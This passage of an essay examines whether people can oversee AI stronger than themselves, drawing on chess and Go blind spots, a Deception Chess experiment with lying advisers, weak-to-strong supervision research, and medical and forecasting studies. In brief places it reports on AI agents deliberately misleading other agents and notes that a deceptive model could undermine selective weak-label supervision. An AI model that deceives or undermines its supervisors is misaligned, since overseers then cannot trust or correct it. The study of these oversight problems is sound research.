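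Another grandmaster did worse after the lesson, on a concept that involved giving up material for space. In the final test, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there. Schut and colleagues treated this as a failure to learn, which is probably right because AlphaZero is so much stronger, but a grandmaster who had found a real flaw in AlphaZero's plan would have received the same mark.

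Nobody in this study caught an error by AlphaZero, and the test wasn't designed to show whether anyone could. A better test for oversight would mix ordinary puzzles with positions that AlphaZero misjudges, such as the locked positions in the Penrose set, and use independently verified solutions. Researchers could then compare grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's concepts with others who had spent the same time on ordinary chess puzzles. Studying the concepts might make grandmasters worse at finding errors if they learned to trust moves that looked typical of AlphaZero.

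People have learned to catch a stronger program's errors by studying its failures, as Pelrine did with cyclic groups and Redecker with problem 120. Each lesson applied to one narrow kind of position.

### What an explanation can reveal

AlphaZero's main lines served as a simple kind of explanation for the grandmasters. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) argue that most methods for explaining AI decisions assume an expert who understands the problem and can easily judge the right action. That assumption fails when the system's strategy is better than the expert's. Some methods imitate the system with a simpler model, such as a short set of rules, but Andrulis and colleagues doubt that such a model would preserve a superhuman strategy. Others highlight the parts of the input that mattered most. These would show a Go player which area of the board influenced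 the program's move, but not that the program had miscounted there.

A program's analysis can also repeat its mistake. When KataGo wrongly evaluates a loop of its stones as safe, its main line doesn't show the loop being captured. A reviewer who reads this analysis carefully may end up more confident in the bad move.

Andrulis and colleagues suggest that explanations of strategy should include hypothetical scenarios and a warning when a situation is unlike those the system was trained on. Both ideas suit the cyclic weakness, where breaking the loop can change KataGo's evaluation dramatically without changing the best move. A reviewer who knows that the change should have made little difference can recognise this as suspicious without knowing the best move. But it is hard to know which change to try, because a Go position allows hundreds of small changes and most of them reveal nothing.

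### Advisers who may be lying

A reviewer who can't judge a move could ask stronger players about it. This works well if the advisers are honest, but someone using AI advisers may not know whether they are. A group on LessWrong tried to test this with human advisers. The organiser, who posts as Zane, describes the first game in *Deception Chess*. A weak player received advice from three stronger players, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. The player knew this but didn't know which adviser was honest.

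Zane estimated the player's rating at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US scale and the advisers' at 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. On those estimates, the player would rarely have won alone. The four people discussed the moves in an online chat for about two and a half hours, and the player won.

The player hadn't worked out whom to trust, though, and at the end thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had mostly suggested good moves to build trust, planning to betray the player later, but the program played so badly that the chance never came. On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a queen move. The liar made up an objection, that the queen might get trapped. An engine later showed that it really could have been, so the lie saved the player from a serious mistake. Near the end, the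 others rejected a good simplifying move from Zane because it looked too much like a trick.

The player reported that comparing suggested moves was much easier than finding them. Human review of a stronger system depends on comparison being easier. The player also avoided risky positions even when the advisers strongly recommended them, which made it harder for a single lie to do serious damage.

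The second game had a larger gap in skill. The player was new to chess and sometimes confused by the notation, while the advisers were rated around 1900. On move 22, one of the liars recommended capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was running out, and the player captured the rook and lost the queen. Afterwards the player was sure that the adviser who had recommended the capture had been lying.

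One player won while trusting the wrong adviser, and the other lost after taking a move from an adviser they later recognised as a liar. This suggests that judging advisers and judging moves are partly separate skills, but there were only two games. Because the games also differed in the players' experience, the advisers' strength and the amount of confusion, they don't show how quickly advice becomes useless as the skill gap grows.

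It may help to have someone other than the player look for the liars. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) studied groups of AI agents in a small chess-based test, where some agents deliberately misled the rest. They compared detection by the participants with detection by a separate observer who followed the discussion without joining it. As their title indicates, they advise against leaving detection to the group. A human player under time pressure might also benefit from a separate observer, although nobody in the deception chess games tried this.

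### Training a stronger model on weaker answers

A person could also give imperfect answers to a stronger model and hope that it learns what they meant without copying their mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the person. The small model, called the supervisor, labelled a set of examples, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. They then compared the student with an identical model trained on the correct answers:

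performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (model trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor solves 30% of problems and the model trained on correct answers solves 70%, a student that solves 46% has recovered 40% of the gap.

In one of their tests, language models from the GPT-4 family had to give the first move of the solution to chess puzzles from the website Lichess. When the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, the student could recover more than 40% of the gap. With the smallest supervisors, it recovered almost nothing. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, which is a bad sign for people supervising systems far above their own level. On a collection of language tasks, however, larger students recovered more, often over half.

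Training progressively larger models in steps helped in chess. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. The largest student models gained most, and accuracy kept rising with size when it would otherwise have levelled off. The same approach helped little on the language tasks and not at all on a third test, predicting which chatbot answers people preferred.

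In all three tests, the students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they copied some of the supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data, a student trained only to match the labels would copy its supervisor perfectly and perform no better. Extra training on chosen positions avoids this problem, because people supply no answers for the program to copy.

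The experiment may also make supervision look easier than it would be for a superhuman system. The students had already learned from large amounts of human writing, which probably included better chess than the supervisors played. A system that had discovered something no human knew might be harder to guide with human answers.

Later research has examined when weak labels help. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) combines a mathematical analysis with a small experiment. A student trained on 75 weakly labelled examples fitted them perfectly but performed about as well as its supervisor on new ones. With 2,000 examples, it overtook the supervisor. With 20,000, it did so earlier in training but got worse as training continued. Too few weak labels, or too much training on them, can therefore prevent a student from improving on its supervisor.

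Other methods use only some of the labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the stronger model uses a weak label only when it estimates that it can't already answer the question correctly. The method worked in the paper's experiments, but it lets the supervised model influence which labels it learns from, and the paper acknowledges that a deceptive model might undermine it. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to learn which weak labels to trust and calls its results near-lossless. It also warns that when new examples differ from familiar ones, confidently wrong labels can stop the student from learning at all. Self-play programs are also most likely to have blind spots in unfamiliar situations.

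The largest improvement came from having AI do the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, 800 hours in total, and raised this to 97% for about $18,000. The experiment used data on which chat responses people prefer, so it doesn't show that the method would work on chess puzzles. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement disappeared in production.

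The copies of Claude could also submit their attempts to a server that measured how much of the gap they had recovered, which was possible only because the researchers already had the correct answers. Anthropic now thinks the main bottleneck is designing tests that automated researchers can improve on without overfitting. In chess, a puzzle with a known solution or a game played to the end can provide such a test. Someone supervising a system on a question that nobody can yet answer has no similar way to tell whether the system has learned the truth or the supervisor's mistakes.

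## Human review of stronger AI in medicine and forecasting

In chess, anyone who doubts a move can play the game out and see who wins. Doctors and forecasters rarely have such a clear check. A radiologist may never find out whether a shadow on an X-ray was pneumonia. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance eventually learns whether it happened, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was right. Mistakes in medicine also do far more harm than a lost game.

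Most AI systems in these fields did not learn by self-play. Programs that read medical images learned from large sets of labelled images, and language models learned first from human writing, so both can pick up human mistakes that AlphaGo Zero was never exposed to. Many of these systems are also at most slightly better than the people reviewing them, so only some of the studies resemble modern chess, where machines are far stronger than humans.

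### Experiments on people advised by AI

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare very different tasks, the meta-analysis used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

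People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly about overrides.

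Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

Both tasks left plenty of room for people and the AI to do better together. If their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That would explain why people classifying birds achieved much of the possible gain while those judging reviews achieved none, though the experiment did not test this directly.

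In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, automated their method by having AI agents find papers on generative AI, read them and extract the results. By late October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results, about 9%, came from experiments that had also tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, the agreement with the earlier analysis makes it unlikely that the loss was limited to older AI.

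Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave participants 30 cases in a single session, without any practice and without showing them the correct answers afterwards. Only ten of the papers included conditions where people found out whether they had been right.

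When participants saw both the AI's explanations and the correct answers, the human-AI combination beat the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.30. With explanations alone, it fell short by 0.31. The 0.30 estimate rests on only 24 results and is compatible with a small loss, and no experiment varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same. In three studies with more detailed data, participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them when they had informative signals about it. That would reduce the loss from bad overrides, but someone who only learns to follow the AI cannot outperform it.

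### Radiologists and a program that beat most of them

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Along with the X-rays, each radiologist sometimes saw the AI's predictions, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both or neither. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

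Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case and used their average judgement as the standard. They then measured how well each radiologist and the AI, CheXpert, ranked patients by risk, using a score called AUC on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CheXpert scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's would have scored 0.88.

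The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Unlike most reviewers in chess, the radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked.

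Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × log(AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds)

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a condition, and the AI makes a prediction that is four times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it. This ratio is the strength of the AI's evidence. If the two judgements were independent, the correct probability would be 50%. The model predicts that the radiologist would report about 30%, because radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

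But the judgements usually overlap, since both come from the same X-ray. If the radiologist had already noticed everything the AI found, the correct probability would still be 20%, and moving to 30% would be a mistake. The radiologists behaved as if the AI were an independent source, which is the same double counting that Amin and colleagues describe. In 22.5% of the assessments, this error pointed them in the wrong direction. So a radiologist can underuse an AI on average and still follow it when they shouldn't.

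Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be better to divide the cases between the AI and radiologists. The AI would decide most of the cases where it was confident, and radiologists would take many of the uncertain ones, usually without seeing its prediction. For one of the main conditions, radiologists would be involved in 51% of cases if missing a diagnosis was considered serious enough. This would take less time and produce fewer errors than having a radiologist read every case. But the calculation uses the experiment's own data, and nobody tested the arrangement on new patients.

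Sending only uncertain cases to people also depends on the AI being uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. KataGo would have sent almost none of its cyclic positions to a person, because it was confident of winning them. A hospital that sends only uncertain cases to people needs some other way to find confident mistakes, such as having radiologists read a random sample of the cases the AI decides alone.

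Radiologists' willingness to overrule an AI can also change with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half of the flagged cases, while others accepted almost all of them.

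Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans per month, and patient mortality did not change. The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned to trust good advice, or that they had less time to question it. Disagreement rates cannot distinguish these explanations without an independent record of who was right. Stable mortality is reassuring, but it is too indirect a measure to show how many diagnoses got better or worse.

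### Dividing the work in breast screening

A large randomised trial in breast screening tested an arrangement where people don't second-guess every AI output. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard reading or to AI-supported reading.

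The AI first estimated each woman's risk of cancer. One radiologist then read each low- or intermediate-risk examination, and two read each high-risk one. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. The AI's main role was therefore to select the examinations where a second reader would be most useful.

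Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds the detection rates from an earlier report on the same trial:

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
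| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The AI group had 12% fewer cancers between screenings, but the difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, and the result showed that it was not.

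The higher sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening out of all those found at screening or before the next one, so 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) gives 80.5%. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.21 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the additional cancers therefore seem unlikely to have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

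MASAI shows that AI can replace much of the second reading without an apparent loss in detection. It does not show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI, because no group of women had their examinations read by the AI alone. The trial also introduced the AI's sorting of examinations and its help with finding suspicious areas at the same time, so we cannot tell from the results how much each contributed.

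A separate Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower came closer to comparing the AI and the radiologists individually. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that the AI alone and the AI with one radiologist each performed on a par with two radiologists. The study also tested AI as a third reader whose results the radiologists could not see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. The radiologists kept their judgements independent, and the AI could refer cases for discussion but could not dismiss any they had selected.

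Results from routine screening programmes were similar. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the share of women called back for further tests hardly changed. A Danish study found that the country's programme detected more cancers and gave fewer false alarms after introducing AI. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of these gains.

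However, mammography AI is not clearly superhuman. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists in earlier reading tests. A review it cites found that AI generally beat radiologists in such tests but roughly matched their performance in real screening. The Swedish results are good evidence for dividing work between roughly equal readers, but weaker evidence about what a radiologist could add to a much stronger system.

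Some programs already make a narrow decision without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial of an AI that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage. It detected the condition in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration. Specialists did not check its answers during the appointment.

### Doctors and a language model

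Diagnosing a patient from their full history differs from sorting images because the doctor has to decide what to ask and which possibilities to consider. Sánchez searched the medical literature in July and August 2026 and found only one randomised trial of AI help with this kind of reasoning. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

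This is the clearest medical case of people adding nothing to a stronger system, as doctors using it scored 16 points lower than it did alone. We can't tell from the scores whether the doctors rejected good answers or asked questions that failed to produce them. Training might help a good deal if they asked poor questions, but if they rejected good answers, they had the same problem as reviewers in Go. Written cases also give doctors no chance to examine patients or notice what patients haven't mentioned, which in practice could give them information that the model lacks.

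GPT-4 was released in 2023 and is now far behind the best models. With a better model, doctors would have fewer errors to correct and would need to choose their overrides more carefully, as the arithmetic in the earlier section showed. But a newer model might also be easier to use well, so the old trial does not show how doctors would perform with AI systems today.

People's diagnoses can still be valuable when no person has the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AI systems. The researchers attribute this to people and AI making different kinds of errors, which tend to cancel out.

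This fits the results of Steyvers and colleagues on distorted pictures. Berger and colleagues write that such gains are well documented when a statistical method combines independent judgements. In the GPT-4 trial, one doctor formed a single answer after consulting the model, whereas in the Max Planck study each member gave a separate diagnosis and a fixed procedure combined them. A hospital could therefore benefit from doctors' knowledge without asking any of them to judge when the AI is wrong, although collecting several human opinions on every patient would be expensive.

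### Automation bias and loss of skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight compared with one's own evidence. Sánchez reviews several experiments in which doctors saw incorrect AI advice. People reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong or when it missed a cancer. In another trial, bad advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works.

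These findings can be reconciled with those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Researchers studying automation bias usually look at cases where the AI is wrong, while Agarwal's team looked at the whole range of predictions. People who underweight good advice can still be misled by bad advice.

Automation bias can raise overall accuracy while making a doctor's review worthless as a safeguard. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 85. A doctor who always follows the AI gets ten more cases right but catches none of the AI's five mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, the doctor working alone would have gotten about four of those five cases right. A hospital that measures only total accuracy would not detect this loss.

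Loss of skill happens more slowly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen helps doctors find them. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it.

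A colonoscopy study published in 2025 measured how well doctors worked without AI after they had got used to it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. The study did not assign anyone to avoid AI, so changes in the patients or workload between the two periods could account for some of the difference. Sánchez treats the result as a warning sign that needs further testing, which seems right for a single study of this design.

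Even if the loss of skill is real, doctors may still find more adenomas with AI than they did without it. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable, or when a hospital relies on the doctor to notice what the AI misses. Professional Go players improved after superhuman programs arrived, but they study with the programs and then have to play without them. A doctor who uses AI in every examination gets no practice working without it. Regular unassisted sessions might preserve the skill, but doctors would miss some growths that the AI would have found.

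Doctors may also need their skills because an AI can perform much worse in a hospital than its developers expected, and deferring to it would then be a mistake. Sánchez cites an independent evaluation of a program already used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Forecasting

In forecasting, the best AI systems have only recently caught up with the best people. The website Metaculus asks people and programs to give probabilities for future events and scores them once the answers are known. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means that the bots did worse per question:

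| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and six finished in the top ten, down from nine the season before.

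Human choices also affect how well the bots do. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the ten best. Developers build many of these bots and compete for prizes, so some of the difference probably comes from their design choices. It could also come from the underlying models, or from luck that helped some bots into the top ten.

Other comparisons show similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had likely matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, on its own test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in late August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written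 that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, says language models have not matched its superforecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also describes a case where news moved the markets without any signal from the US Federal Reserve. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Good Judgment argues that an AI that relies on market prices would have shifted its forecasts with the market.

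If that happens often, it would give a forecaster a specific reason to override an AI, much as a surrounded loop does for a Go player. But one example chosen by a company with a commercial interest is little evidence that it happens often. Sometimes the market moves because traders know something, and a forecaster who always resisted such moves would then make a good forecast worse.

Since people and AI are now about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts might beat either. Suppose both have the same average squared error, B, and ρ is again the correlation between their errors. The average of the two forecasts then has a squared error of

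B × (1 + ρ) / 2

Surprising events tend to cause errors in both human and AI forecasts, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is probably high. If ρ were 0.9 and the two were equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would reduce the squared error by 5%. But if the human's squared error were more than about 11% larger than the AI's, an equal average would do worse than the AI alone. Giving the human less weight would let averaging help even when the gap is larger, provided that someone could estimate the right weight from past results.

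No published study appears to have tested whether people can improve the best current AI forecasts by adjusting them. Researchers could ask professional forecasters to record their own probabilities, then show them the AI's and let them submit a final forecast. The researchers could then compare the final forecasts with the AI's and with a simple average of the AI's and the forecasters' initial ones. If the final forecasts beat the AI's but not the average, the forecasters would have useful knowledge but no particular skill at deciding when to use it.

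## The case for human decision in high-stakes matters

If that experiment showed that forecasters' adjustments added nothing, a company that buys forecasts could stop paying for the adjustments. But accuracy is only part of the case for human decision, so that result alone wouldn't justify courts letting an AI sentence people or armies letting one choose targets.

The case rests on five premises: people catch some errors that the system can't; the system's stated aim leaves out things that matter; someone has to be accountable for the decision; the people affected have a claim to a human decision; and the power to stop the system limits rare disasters. Higher accuracy could directly undermine the first premise, but it doesn't refute most of the others.

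### Errors that people can catch

A system can be more accurate overall than its reviewer and still miss things the reviewer would catch, such as a threatened loop of stones in Go or a detail in a patient's history.

But reviewers also change correct answers. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding people lowered performance on average when the AI outperformed people working alone. A defender of human review can reply that people in such experiments were usually free to override any of the AI's answers. A hospital could instead let doctors overrule its AI only when they know something it wasn't given, such as an allergy missing from the patient's record.

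That narrower permission can still help when the system is better than reviewers on average. It stops helping once the system is more accurate than they are in every kind of case they can recognise, so improvements in the system's accuracy alone can make this premise false. A hospital that relies on the premise has to keep checking whether its doctors' overrides still help.

### What the stated aim leaves out

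In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI renew prescriptions. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected in an interview with Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as getting the answer.

Suppose one cancer treatment gives a pianist a 60% chance of surviving five years but will probably damage the nerves in their hands. Another gives a 50% chance and spares the hands. An AI built to maximise survival would recommend the first, but the pianist could reasonably choose the second, however accurate the AI's survival predictions were.

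Developers could try to add what is missing, for example by having the AI ask patients what they care about. Language models can hold that conversation, which busy doctors often skip. Doctors also have aims that patients would not endorse, such as avoiding lawsuits. Still, people tend to discover what they left out only when an unexpected case comes up, as the CoastRunners researchers did.

This premise holds however well the system pursues its stated aim, and would fail only if the system also became better than people at working out what they want. Until then, it is a good reason for having people set the aim and for letting patients refuse treatment. It is a much weaker reason for having a doctor approve every routine prescription, because the aim of those prescriptions is rarely in dispute.

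### Someone to answer for it

A patient harmed by a doctor's decision can ask for the doctor's reasons, complain to a licensing board and sue. If a program made the decision, its developers may have been unable to foresee the error and the hospital unable to detect it. Nobody would then be clearly to blame, a situation philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

The law already has a partial answer, since it makes companies pay for harm from defective products even when no one approved each item. Utah took this approach when it let Nolla Health use an AI to prescribe acne treatments. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm that the AI's output causes. A company with good insurance may well compensate patients more reliably than a single doctor could.

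Compensation does not settle every complaint, though, because a company can treat it as a cost of doing business. An officer who orders an unlawful attack can go to prison, but only if the officer had enough control to be at fault.

People harmed by a system's error have a right to an explanation from someone responsible for it, even if the system errs only once in a million cases. But the responsible person need not be the one who reviews each case. A hospital director who chose the system, tested it and can withdraw it may be better placed to answer for its errors than a doctor who had a minute to approve its output.

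### A claim to a human decision

Some people would object to a machine sentencing them to prison even if it made fewer mistakes than judges do. They might want to plead with someone who understands what losing one's freedom is like. A judge also holds office under public rules that citizens can change. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation partly recognises this objection by restricting decisions made solely by machine when they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, that person can ask for a human to intervene.

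Requiring a human decision can lead to more errors. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5% of 10,000 valid disability claims and an AI would wrongly refuse 2%. If officials decide, 300 more people lose money they are entitled to, and they may not feel that a human decision was worth the loss.

Allowing appeals avoids most of this drawback. The AI can decide first, and anyone it refuses can then ask for a human hearing, so people who want a human decision get one. A person targeted by a weapon can't appeal, which is a reason to require human judgement before an attack. But a civilian near the target would probably prefer whichever arrangement makes fewer mistakes, even if no human decides.

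People can still have a claim to a human decision when an AI system is more accurate, but the more accurate the system, the more avoidable errors result from honouring that claim. The claim is strongest where the state punishes people and weak where they have freely chosen an automated service.

### A power to stop

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, and ground radar had detected nothing. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

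A reviewer who often blocks good actions can still be worth having when a single bad one would be catastrophic, as the earlier veto arithmetic showed. Even an AI with high average accuracy can be dangerous if many people rely on it, because one error can affect them all. Suppose 1,000 hospitals face the same unfamiliar disease. If doctors at each hospital independently have a 1% chance of choosing a harmful treatment, about ten hospitals will choose one. If all the hospitals follow one AI with a 0.5% chance of error, the expected number falls to five, but there is a one-in-200 chance that all 1,000 choose a harmful treatment.

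But stopping can also be disastrous, for example when a missile-defence system has correctly detected an incoming missile and its operator has only seconds to respond. People who have approved thousands of correct recommendations may approve the next one out of habit. Petrov's case is famous partly because he was right, so it doesn't show how often people in his position would be right.

People can deal with the lack of time by setting limits in advance. US stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically if the market falls 7% in a day. Habit is harder to deal with. The case for letting a person stop the system holds even if the system is more accurate on average, but it fails if disasters become so unlikely that mistaken stops do more harm, or if the person can't recognise a disaster in time. The chance of a disaster is usually hard to estimate, so it makes sense to keep the power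 to stop the system wherever using it would do little harm.

### How Go differs from medicine, weapons and driving

Four differences limit how far the findings from Go apply to medicine, weapons and driving:

| | Go | Medicine | Weapons | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the aim exact? | Yes, the rules determine who won | Partly, since patients value different things | No, commanders must weigh civilian harm against military advantage | Mostly, though safety, speed and comfort can conflict |
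| Do results come quickly? | Yes, when the game ends | Sometimes, but some take years and others never become clear | The strike does, but whether the target was lawful may stay disputed | Yes for crashes, but serious ones are rare |
| Can anyone replay an error? | Yes, exactly and from any position | No, each patient is treated once | Only in exercises and simulations | Partly, using recorded sensor data |
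| Is there a safe default? | No, but a lost game does no harm | Often, by waiting or referring the patient, except in emergencies | Usually holding fire, except under attack | Usually slowing or stopping, except in fast traffic |

Being able to replay errors matters most for finding hidden weaknesses. Exposing KataGo's trouble with loops took about a million games, and nobody can test a medical AI on a million patients just to see where it fails. Developers can use simulated patients, but a simulation contains only the kinds of illness and behaviour its designers thought to include.

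In war, an enemy has good reason to look for such weaknesses and can keep them secret until it needs them, so an autonomous weapon's good record would offer little reassurance.

Driving is the closest of the three to Go. Most people agree on what a good journey is, a crash is obvious at once, and a car in trouble can usually slow down. The case for a human driver therefore depends mostly on the first and last premises, and a long enough safety record can counter them. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several US cities.

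Medical decisions vary too widely for a single answer on whether a human should make them. A doctor can stop an acne cream that isn't working, but withdrawing life support can't be undone once the patient has died.

### Oversight in name only

A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they can affect the result. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, makes this point in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and argues that they depend on people doing things the evidence suggests they can't do, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He concludes that these policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

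*The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Green and Kak, 2021) points out a circularity in which agencies install algorithms to make up for people's shortcomings, then ask people to catch the algorithms' errors. Working conditions often make this harder. Commenting on reviews of banned Gmail accounts, Green said that overseers have tight schedules and many cases (*Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, Ford School, 2025). A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day, for example, would have 72 seconds for each.

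*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when something goes wrong, even if the operator had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for an aircraft that software flies for most of the journey.

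A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case. An Uber test car with a safety driver hit and killed a woman crossing the road. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver neglected to watch the road, but Uber had relied on one person to stay alert in a car that nearly always drove itself, which made a lapse much more likely.

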